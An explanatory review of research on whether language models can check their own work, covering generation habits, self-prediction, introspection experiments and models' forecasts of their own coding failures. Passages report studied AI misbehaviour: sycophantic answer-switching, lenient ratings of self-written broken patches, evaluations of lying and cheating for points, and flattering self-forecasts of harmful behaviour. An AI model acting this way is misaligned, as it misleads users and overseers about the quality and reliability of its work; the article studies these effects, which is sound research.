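# Can language models use knowledge of their own habits to check their own work?

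## What an audit by the author model requires

In self-verification, a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) produces an answer and then judges whether it is correct. Self-verification is already part of ordinary software work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents (language models that edit files and run commands with little supervision) that write code and then review their own pull requests, the proposed changes that a second programmer would normally check. Early self-correction methods also had a model criticise its own draft and rewrite it.

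Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the largest number in a list. The model writes code that sets a variable called `best` to 0, loops through the list, and replaces `best` with any larger number it finds. Given 3, 8 and 5, the function returns 8. The user then asks the model whether the function is right.

The function is wrong. Given −4 and −2, it returns 0, which is not in the list. To catch this, the model has to notice the starting value and think of a list that exposes the error. But the model has not changed since it wrote the line, so whatever made 0 seem like a sensible starting value still influences it when it checks. Could knowing something about its own habits help the model do better?

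### Where habits come from

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A separate procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the step repeats. Sampling means picking at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities without changing their order. Raschka gives an example with five candidate tokens, whose probabilities are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. At a temperature of 0.5, the highest probability rises to 0.734 and the lowest falls to 0.003. A procedure that always picks the most likely token gives the same response every time, small numerical differences aside, according to the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*.

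Because the probabilities are uneven, a model tends to produce certain things for a given kind of prompt, such as a preferred function, a layout or a type of mistake. Each of these tendencies is a generation habit. Some habits are loose. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, sampled five versions of the largest-number function from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7; three called Python's built-in `max()` and two used a loop. Other habits are nearly fixed. When Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name a tree in one word, 95% of the answers were oak. Claude Fable 5 answered gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese and mango all eight times it was asked for a fruit.

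The same thing happens in code. *What Fable Actually Chooses* recorded which tools Claude Fable 5 chose when no prompt named one. All 55 of its picks for automated building and testing were GitHub Actions, and all 21 for payments were Stripe. The report comes from Amplifying, a company that sells such benchmarks to toolmakers. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat older models and found the numerical library NumPy in responses to 192 of 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it.

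What is common in the world's text is a poor guide to a model's habits. Only 14 of Parikh's 96 categories had a winning answer that was also the most frequent word in text among the answers given. On open models with published intermediate versions, the largest step toward the winning answers came with supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a model on example responses. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models and found at least one of 11 words, among them "Elias" and "lighthouse", in 88.3% of them. The training data are public for one of the four models, OLMo 3. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its later training stages contained any of the 11 words, so a small part of the data had apparently set a very strong habit.

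Some habits are common across language models, and others are particular to one model. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that identified with 97.1% accuracy which of five models had written a text, so a model has habits of its own to know about. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced the loss of variety in OLMo 3 to the model's weights, the learned numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use, and ruled out the format of its written reasoning as the source. A model that checks its own work uses the same weights it wrote with, so there is reason to expect its habits to persist during the check.

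### Three kinds of knowledge

A model auditing a function it wrote could try to answer three questions: what it would typically write there, where it typically makes mistakes, and whether a given line is wrong.

A self-prediction answers the question about typical writing: the model forecasts its output, and researchers compare the forecast with what it then produces. Such forecasts can miss badly. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its code for another small task, measuring how deeply parentheses nest, was to call certain built-in functions. It put the probability at 0.92, reasoning that `max()` was the idiomatic choice. Only one of five samples called it. Nor does a model's advice reliably match its practice. When Twist and colleagues asked eight models for the best programming language for a project and then had them start the project, the top recommendation matched the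 language they used most in 7 of 40 cases. (Researchers also dispute whether accurate self-predictions involve introspection, meaning a self-report that draws on information an outside observer lacks.)

Identifying a model's weaknesses requires a record of its outputs that a person or program has checked for errors. Such records exist. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 code samples with compilation or runtime errors, from seven models in four programming languages, and found that the types of error varied strongly between models and between languages. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) lists missing corner cases and invented objects among the most common faults of PanGu-Coder, an early code model. A different style of prompt reduced the invented objects but increased another kind of error, so a list of a model's weaknesses may hold only for the kind of request that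 produced it.

Even if the model could predict its own function word for word, including `best = 0`, the prediction would contain the bug without identifying it. A strong habit can be good, like calling `max()`, or bad, like starting from 0, and the model can't tell which from the habit's frequency. To get from "I would write this" to "this is wrong", the model needs a fact about the task rather than about itself, here that a list may hold only negative numbers.

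Knowledge of its error patterns is more useful to a model, but it isn't enough for an audit. For example, knowledge that the model mishandles a corner case in 20% of its functions applies equally to every function, so it can't by itself identify the faulty ones. It can suggest inputs to test, such as an empty list or a list of negative numbers. But unless the model runs or traces the code on such inputs, this knowledge doesn't help it check the function.

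### The case for hope and the case for doubt

The optimistic case for self-audits rests on three premises: checking an answer can be easier than producing it, a model's mistakes fall into patterns, and the model can know those patterns. If all three hold, the model can look where its mistakes are likely to be, and should find more of them than a checker with no idea where to start.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an equation, which may take several steps to solve, while checking a proposed solution takes one substitution. The advantage depends on the task. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), 37 models checked answers on nine benchmarks, and the gains were larger on Sudoku, logic and mathematics than on factual recall, where the checker needs the same knowledge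 as the answerer. Code contains both kinds of problem: one well-chosen input exposes the faulty starting value, but noticing a mistake about how an obscure library behaves depends on recall.

The premise that the model can know its own patterns is weak. Claude Opus 4.7 misjudged its use of `max()` by a wide margin, and the models in *Style, Not Self* (2026) could barely recognise their own code, with balanced accuracy between 49.4% and 58.2%, where guessing gives 50%. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that with practice, even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately. But they also became better at judging another model's solutions, which suggests that they gained a general skill in checking more than self-knowledge.

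The argument for doubting self-verification is that many wrong answers come from a mistaken belief about the task. The model still holds that belief when it checks its work, and a check that relies on the belief will approve the answer. Self-verification will therefore tend to miss the errors the model is prone to make.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from engineering. It examined 249 failed programs that coding agents wrote for finite element analysis, a method for calculating such things as the stresses in a structure. The agents had tested their own work, but in 71 cases (28.5%) the program and the reference calculations the agent used to check it shared an unvalidated assumption or error. Jin and colleagues found something similar in questions about medical images. When a model had answered wrongly and the researchers asked the question again with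 the first answer hidden, it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. The figure does not carry over to code, because the models were fairly small open ones and an answer about a scan cannot be checked by substituting a number into an equation. The result does show how a model checking its answer can end up solving the problem again and making the same mistake.

Some errors, though, are accidents of sampling. A token with a probability of 0.03 is still sometimes sampled, and if it is wrong, the model's own probabilities favour something better, so a second look has a fair chance of catching the error. If the wrong token was the most probable one, the model starts the second look favouring it again. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) is consistent with this. The model it studied detected some of its own wrong answers, and its verdicts followed how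 plausible an answer looked. When shown wrong answers it had not produced, it changed the answer 99% of the time if the substitute was unrelated to the question and 75% of the time if the substitute was hard to dismiss. An author model may therefore be decent at catching accidental errors but poor at catching habitual ones, because those look natural to it.

### What an approval is worth

Approving a wrong answer is a false acceptance, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker approves. Approving a right answer is a true acceptance, with its rate defined in the same way over the right answers. Neither rate is what a user most wants to know, which is how often an approved answer is wrong. That also depends on how often the author errs. Write w for the share of all answers that are wrong, f for the false acceptance rate and t for the true acceptance rate.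 Then:

share of approved answers that are wrong = (w × f) / (w × f + (1 − w) × t)

The numerator is the number of wrong answers the checker approves, and the denominator is the total number it approves. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the checker approves 90% of the 800 right ones, or 720.

| False acceptance rate | Wrong answers approved | All answers approved | Share of approvals that are wrong | Share of all verdicts that are correct |
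|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 760 | 5.3% | 88% |
| 70% | 140 | 860 | 16.3% | 78% |
| 90% | 180 | 900 | 20.0% | 74% |

Without any check, 20% of the answers are wrong. If a checker approves 20% of the wrong answers, only 5.3% of the answers it approves are wrong. If it approves 70% of the wrong answers, that figure rises to 16.3%, and a user who trusts its approvals gains very little. The models that Jin and colleagues tested on medical images were close to this rate, approving 71.0% of wrong answers on average. A checker that approves 90% of wrong answers approves right answers just as often, so its approval carries no information.

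Lu and colleagues use the same arithmetic for their main measure, verifier gain, which is the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example, verifier gain is 14.7 percentage points at 20% false acceptance, 3.7 at 70% and zero at 90%. It estimates how much a system would improve if the author kept producing answers until the checker approved one, and it predicted the actual improvement well in trials with up to ten attempts.

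The accuracy figures in the last column of the table can mislead. A checker that approves everything gets 80% of its verdicts correct, because 80% of the answers are right. The checker with 70% false acceptance gets only 78% correct, although its approvals are slightly informative. A checker's accuracy means less by itself the more often the author model is right. *The Future of Facts* (2026) accounts for this by requiring a useful checker's accuracy to exceed 0.9 when one candidate answer in ten is wrong.

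### Scores, and where the test answers come from

Many checkers give a score, say from 0 to 10, instead of a yes or no. The usual measure of how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three right answers score 9, 8 and 5 and two wrong ones score 6 and 2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model that gives all its functions the same 20% chance of being wrong has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, however accurate the 20% is.

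AUROC measures how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the pass mark, so a high AUROC does not guarantee a low false acceptance rate. If every right answer scores 9 and every wrong answer scores 7, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a user who accepts anything above 6 will accept every wrong answer.

Both figures can also mislead if the test answers are not ones the model has just produced. A test is on-policy when the model judges output it has just produced, and off-policy when it judges fixed examples from elsewhere. Fixed examples are convenient because every checker sees the same ones, but a coding agent that reviews its own work is judging on-policy. Khullar and colleagues had models write patches for real software problems and rate their correctness. When a patch was presented in a new conversation as the user's, the ratings separated working patches from broken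 ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same turn it wrote it, and 0.92 when it did so in a follow-up turn. The ratings rose most for incorrect code. The effect was weaker or absent with patches from other sources, so a developer who chooses a pass mark using fixed examples may set it too low for the agent's own work.

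## Whether self-prediction draws on knowledge of oneself

A model can correctly predict its own output without any knowledge specific to itself. For example, suppose a model is asked whether it would call `max()` when writing a function to find the largest number. It might reason that most Python programmers use `max()`, that language models tend to write what most programmers write, and that it will probably use `max()` too. Any other model could make the same prediction by the same reasoning.

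Whether a model has knowledge specific to itself matters for auditing because a model is a biased reviewer of its own work. The bias might be worth accepting if the model also knew something about its tendencies that others could not find out as easily. But if it knows only how AI systems behave in general, another model that did not write the code can review it with the same knowledge.

Privileged access is information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. The term comes from the philosophy of mind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger. Other people have to observe your behaviour to know whether you are hungry, but you can know without doing so.

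The outsider must have the same evidence as the model, because a model can also learn about itself from the outside. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept. They can correctly report whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. Under the paper's definition, a model's self-report therefore counts as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any an outsider could use with equal or less computation. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) similarly gives the outsider equal resources and access to the model's inputs and outputs. A model that samples five versions of a function and counts the calls to `max()` fails both tests, since anyone who can run the model can do the same.

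### Two models trained on one model's behaviour

The usual test for privileged access comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict features of responses they had not yet given. One question was what the second character of the model's response would be if it were asked to complete a sentence beginning "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the original prompt in a separate conversation and compared its response with the prediction.

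Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained them further on 30,000 examples of the models' own behaviour and tested them on kinds of prompts left out of that training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The examples might have taught GPT-4o only general facts about its behaviour, which any model trained on them could learn. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict each other's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time, while Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. The advantage reversed when the models swapped roles, with GPT-4o predicting itself at 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicting GPT-4o at 36.6%, so Llama was not just better at prediction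 in general. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Llama's training examples recorded only its most likely response to each prompt, but its forecasts also tracked how often it gave other responses. On one task, training reduced the average gap between forecast and actual frequencies from 23.0 points to 8.7, compared with a gap of 21.3 for another model trained to predict Llama's responses.

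In a follow-up, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. This training included no questions about what the model would respond. On new prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had shifted, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had memorised a description of itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour, so GPT-4o's predictions apparently depend on some of the same processes that produce its responses.

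Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and earlier layers might work out the start of the response ("Fuji") while later ones extract the property the question asks about ("u"). They did not test this, but it fits the failures they report. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when the question concerned a longer response, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Models also lost their advantage at predicting themselves when the question was about sycophancy, measured by whether a model would switch its answer when a user asked if it was sure. Llama predicted its own switching with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, reached 76.5%.

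Predicting a property of one's own code is more like the film review task than the mountain task. Whether a function fails on negative numbers depends on a starting value, a comparison and a return statement that may be many tokens apart. A model that works out only the first few tokens of its response can't foresee how these will combine. Binder and colleagues point out that even for the simple tasks, one could run the model on the prompt and look at the response.

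Later versions of the test have given mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Neither model predicted its own answers better than the other model did after training on the same record. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models answered three kinds of question about their own internal workings better than other models did, even more capable ones. It also found that a model explained another model better the more similar the two were, which suggests a different reading of Binder and colleagues' result.

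### Similarity and the temperature test

GPT-4o might predict Llama's behavior badly just because the two models come from different companies and were trained on different data. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a fair test needs a second model nearly identical to the one being predicted. They tested 21 open models, including versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers from which training began.

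They measured each model's sense of grammar in two ways, using pairs of sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the prompted measure, the researchers asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". If a model can consult its own probabilities, its prompted preferences should follow its own direct preferences more closely than they follow a nearly identical model's direct preferences.

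On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to be informative, the correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model (0 means that two measures are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly). Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones, but once the researchers accounted for similarity, models had no extra advantage in predicting themselves. A second experiment asked which of two words better continued a text. Some of the texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, which have no correct answer that would lead all the models to agree. The models again showed no special access to themselves.

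This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models also did poorly before training. Song and colleagues didn't train their models in self-prediction, and they acknowledge that larger or closed models might do better. They offer another explanation for the gap between Llama and GPT-4o. If that explanation is right, a sister model could predict a model's output about as well as the model itself can. That wouldn't make the sister model a good reviewer, though, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

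Song, Lederman and colleagues asked four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature setting was high or low. The prompts asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or neither, on subjects such as elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, largely regardless of the real setting. When the researchers showed the prompts and sentences to other models, the models that had written the sentences guessed no more accurately than the others, and accuracy was no better than chance.

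That result is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems. Temperature acts only after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network has no internal trace of the setting, which can only be inferred from the text. The experiment does show how easily a plausible inference can be mistaken for self-knowledge. If a model had written a dull sentence at a low temperature and reported "low", it would have seemed to be introspecting.

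### Forecasting one's own rates of behaviour

The tests so far concern small properties of single responses. An auditor would rather know about tendencies, such as how often a model's functions fail on unusual inputs. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), the largest test of that kind of self-knowledge, ran nine evaluations on twelve models, counting Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro twice each, with reasoning on and off. The evaluations covered knowledge, demographic bias, sycophancy, lying under pressure, cheating for points and several kinds of misconduct by agents, but not code review.

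In the sycophancy evaluation, for instance, a model answers questions in various academic subjects, and a user then insists on a different answer. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in each subject. They also asked the model to forecast those rates, and correlated the forecasts with the measured rates across subjects. A model that forecasts 0% for every subject scores zero, because its forecasts don't distinguish subjects where it gives up correct answers more often from those where it does so less often.

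The researchers varied how much the forecaster knew and whom the question was about:

| Information given | Whose behaviour or answers | Mean correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates elsewhere in the evaluation | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
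| The same measured rates | An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |
| No forecast | Other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | 0.53 |

Direct self-report had almost no predictive value (0.04). Showing the model the exact questions raised the figure to 0.24, but it did just as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28, a difference within the margin of error). Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better than its own answers did. Some of that lead probably comes from averaging, which cancels out the errors of individual forecasts. Even without averaging, a model's forecasts correlated only slightly better with its own behaviour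 (0.27) than with another model's (0.25).

Records of past behaviour are especially relevant to auditing, since a developer could easily give a model its own error statistics. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of such a record than the model that the record described. In a further check, six models were each given all six models' records, and did no better with their own (0.24) than with the others' (0.25).

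A model can only show knowledge of itself where it differs from other models, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behaviour is particular to one model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the correlation that a perfect forecaster would reach given the noise in the measurements. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share of the variation that is specific to the model is 0.56, or a little over half.

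The share was about 0.04 for accuracy on knowledge questions. Models find the same subjects hard, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge could hardly improve on a forecast for AI systems in general, and its failure to do so is little evidence that it lacks self-knowledge. The share was about 0.97 for tests of whether an agent breaks company policy, so a null result there should be much stronger evidence. The models' forecasts from the exact material reached only 0.11, but they saw just the opening of a long interaction, which would be hard to forecast with any amount of self-knowledge. The demographic bias evaluation avoids both problems, since the behaviour is a single yes-or-no decision, such as one about a loan, and models differ a lot in how they decide. On that evaluation, forecasts scored 0.26 whether the questions were about the model itself or about AI agents in general.

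Models' forecasts of their own behaviour, made from the exact questions, added a little to what other models' behaviour already predicted (a partial correlation of 0.12), mainly for demographic bias and sycophancy. This improvement might come from self-knowledge, or from something general in the questions that the average of the other models did not capture.

The one clear effect of naming the model as the subject was a more flattering forecast. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points below when they had the exact questions. On knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the forecast. Asking a model what it would do seems to prompt a statement of policy, often a rate of zero, while asking about AI agents in general prompts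 an estimate of frequency. If the same bias affects code, a developer who wants a realistic figure for how often a model's functions fail should ask it about coding models in general.

The three larger models' self-reports were not clearly more accurate than those of the smaller models. The estimated improvement was 0.02, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest gain is possible.

Training might supply the missing knowledge, but it also changes the behaviour the model is supposed to predict. Li had noted that learning to explain itself may change a model's behaviour, so the explanations may no longer fit. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how readily they said yes to questions about themselves. Llama 3.3 70B became much better at predicting this tendency (the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93), but the tendency shifted by about 27 percentage points.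 Gemma 4 31B also improved, from 0.76 to 0.95, with a shift of only 5 points, so training doesn't always cause a large shift. However, none of the training broadly improved prediction of other behaviours.

### What a model can detect inside itself

The best evidence that models have some access to their own workings comes from experiments that change those workings directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) altered the activations (the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text) of Claude models. To find a pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations when the model was about to talk about dust and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added that pattern while the model was working on something else, a method called concept injection. The prompt told the model that researchers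 might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. To succeed, it had to identify the injected concept, and it had to say that it noticed something before writing the concept's name, so that it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. The injected patterns also did not make it say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards saying yes.

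The other 80% of trials failed. Sometimes the model denied noticing anything, but its reply drifted towards the injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it said there was no injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When the injection was too strong, the model lost track of the conversation or produced garbled text. Success also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection.

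Other papers have reproduced the basic effect in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026), for example, did so with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. It is less clear what the models detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even after being told how to distinguish the two, so they may have detected only that something was odd. (Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Claude because its activations are not accessible outside Anthropic.) *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found evidence of introspection that its controls could not explain, but the models' ability to detect an anomaly was apparently separate from their ability to identify the concept. According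 to a summary in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they often made up an answer about which concept it was.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to self-review. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in Claude's reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey repeated the trial but injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the reply, Claude often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the pattern for another random word did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the reply. So Claude was apparently using activations from before the reply to check the word against what it had been about to say.

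This is privileged access that could help a reviewer, because an outsider who sees only the text doesn't have those activations. But it shows only whether the code matches what the model intended to write, and the intended code may contain a bug. A check against earlier intentions might catch an accident of sampling, but it would miss the bug of starting `best` at 0 if 0 was by far the most probable value. The model would also lose this access if the code came back in a new conversation without the original request, where models can barely recognise their own code.

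### A momentary state is not a habit

Lindsey's experiments concern a model's internal state at one moment. Generation habits show up only across many prompts, so a model could detect a momentary state without knowing its habits. Blandfort and Pawar separated these two abilities by training newer models in the style of Binder and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B got much better at predicting properties of single responses, from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its self-reports about rates of behaviour hardly improved, from a correlation of 0.18 to 0.19.

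They hypothesize that when a model processes a prompt, it computes much of what it would say in response, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. Under this hypothesis, no single prompt makes the model compute how often it behaves in some way across thousands of prompts. That rate exists only as a consequence of the weights, so the model can learn it as a fact but can't look it up. The same would apply to code. While writing the largest-number function, a model may well represent that it is about to write 0, but it doesn't have to represent that it starts from 0 in, say, a third of such functions.

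Most of the other positive findings concern single responses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour more than a different model's explanation did, even when the other model was stronger. However, the other models came from different model families, so their being less similar to the model they explained could account for some of the advantage.

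Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for privileged information about whether a model's answer will be correct. They trained simple classifiers to predict this from the model's activations as it read the question, and compared them with classifiers that used another model's activations. Over all questions, the two did about equally well. But models tend to get the same questions right, which lets one model's activations stand in for another's. When only one of the two models was right, the model's own activations were about 5% more informative on factual questions, but had no consistent advantage on mathematics. A factual answer depends on what a particular model has stored, which another model may not share, whereas the activations of any model of similar ability seem to reflect how difficult a mathematics problem is. Because classifiers extracted this information,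 the result doesn't show that the models could report it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. For habits, an external record looks more promising than introspection. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model that can search a log of its past behaviour could describe itself accurately without any inner access. A different model could search the same log, and in their experiments it used the information at least as well.

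## Estimating and reporting one's own failures

A model that can't describe its habits might still be able to predict or detect its own failures. It could warn of them before attempting a task, while working on it, or in a report afterwards. These warnings would help an auditor who has too much code to review start with the riskiest parts.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model writes ten functions and six of them work. Forecaster A gives every function a 60% chance of working. Forecaster B gives 95% to each of the six that work and 85% to each of the four that fail.

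Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the functions it rates at 60% work. But it has no discrimination, meaning it can't tell successes from failures, so its AUROC is 0.5. Forecaster B discriminates perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it is badly calibrated. Its forecasts average 91%, so it is overconfident by 31 percentage points.

Discrimination is more useful than calibration to an auditor, who can use past results to correct poor calibration. An auditor who notices that the functions B rates at 85% always fail can send them to a reviewer, but no adjustment to A's forecasts would show which four functions are broken. Calibration matters more when a model acts on its own forecasts, for example when it decides whether to attempt a task.

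### Before the attempt

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how well models forecast their own success on 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of practical problems that use software libraries. They showed a model each task, warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake, and asked how likely it was to solve the task in one attempt. Separately, they had the model write the code and ran it against tests. They turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

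Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts contained some information about which tasks they would fail. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at this than weaker ones. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and AUROC appeared to improve, though most still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models.

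In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested what such forecasts do to a model's decisions. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for a wrong one. The model could decline a contract, and it could see how its earlier ones had turned out. On average it was able to solve half of the tasks, so accepting everything would only break even:

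expected profit per contract = $0.50 × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents per contract, and a perfect forecaster earns 50. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its forecasts after repeated failures, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose even though its AUROC did not. It could apparently distinguish solvable from unsolvable tasks slightly from the start, but it earned nothing from this until it began to turn work down. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the main problem was that the forecasts were too high.

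However, this experiment provides little evidence about self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models originally tested had solved and 193 that they had all failed. A model could therefore do well by knowing which tasks are hard for language models in general.

Newer models did not do clearly better on harder work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose software problems require changes to about four files on average. A second copy of the model read the task and existing code, without running anything, and estimated the chance of success.

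| Model | Actual success rate | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after reading the finished patch | Average forecast after reading the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 61% |

All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the attempt than after it, when they could see the patch. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant (the plausible range for Claude's 0.64 runs from 0.49 to 0.78). Gemini's forecasts before the attempt averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another.

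A model's behaviour can also show that a question is difficult for it. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models could answer a science question directly or first search for missing knowledge. They searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong.

Training can improve a model's forecasts, but it seems to teach the model mostly about the tasks. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) trained models that process images to predict their own accuracy on different kinds of visual task. The models learned how accurate they were overall, but training on their own results taught them no more about which kinds of task were hard for them than training on another model's results did. The average accuracy of other models already identified the harder of two kinds of task in 94% to 98% of pairs. Blandfort and Pawar likewise found that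 models gained little from records of their own behaviour when forecasting it.

### During the attempt

Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every action on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier relative of SWE-bench Pro. Only four separated their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after their first action, although one would expect working on a task to show a model how hard it is. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose early on, when they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, and then fell as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without.

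Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through an attempt to 17% three quarters of the way through, closer to the true success rate of 27%. But its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52, because its estimates dropped as much for successful attempts as for failing ones. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work for its estimate, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy that read a record of the work so far. In neither study would a falling estimate be a good reason to stop an attempt.

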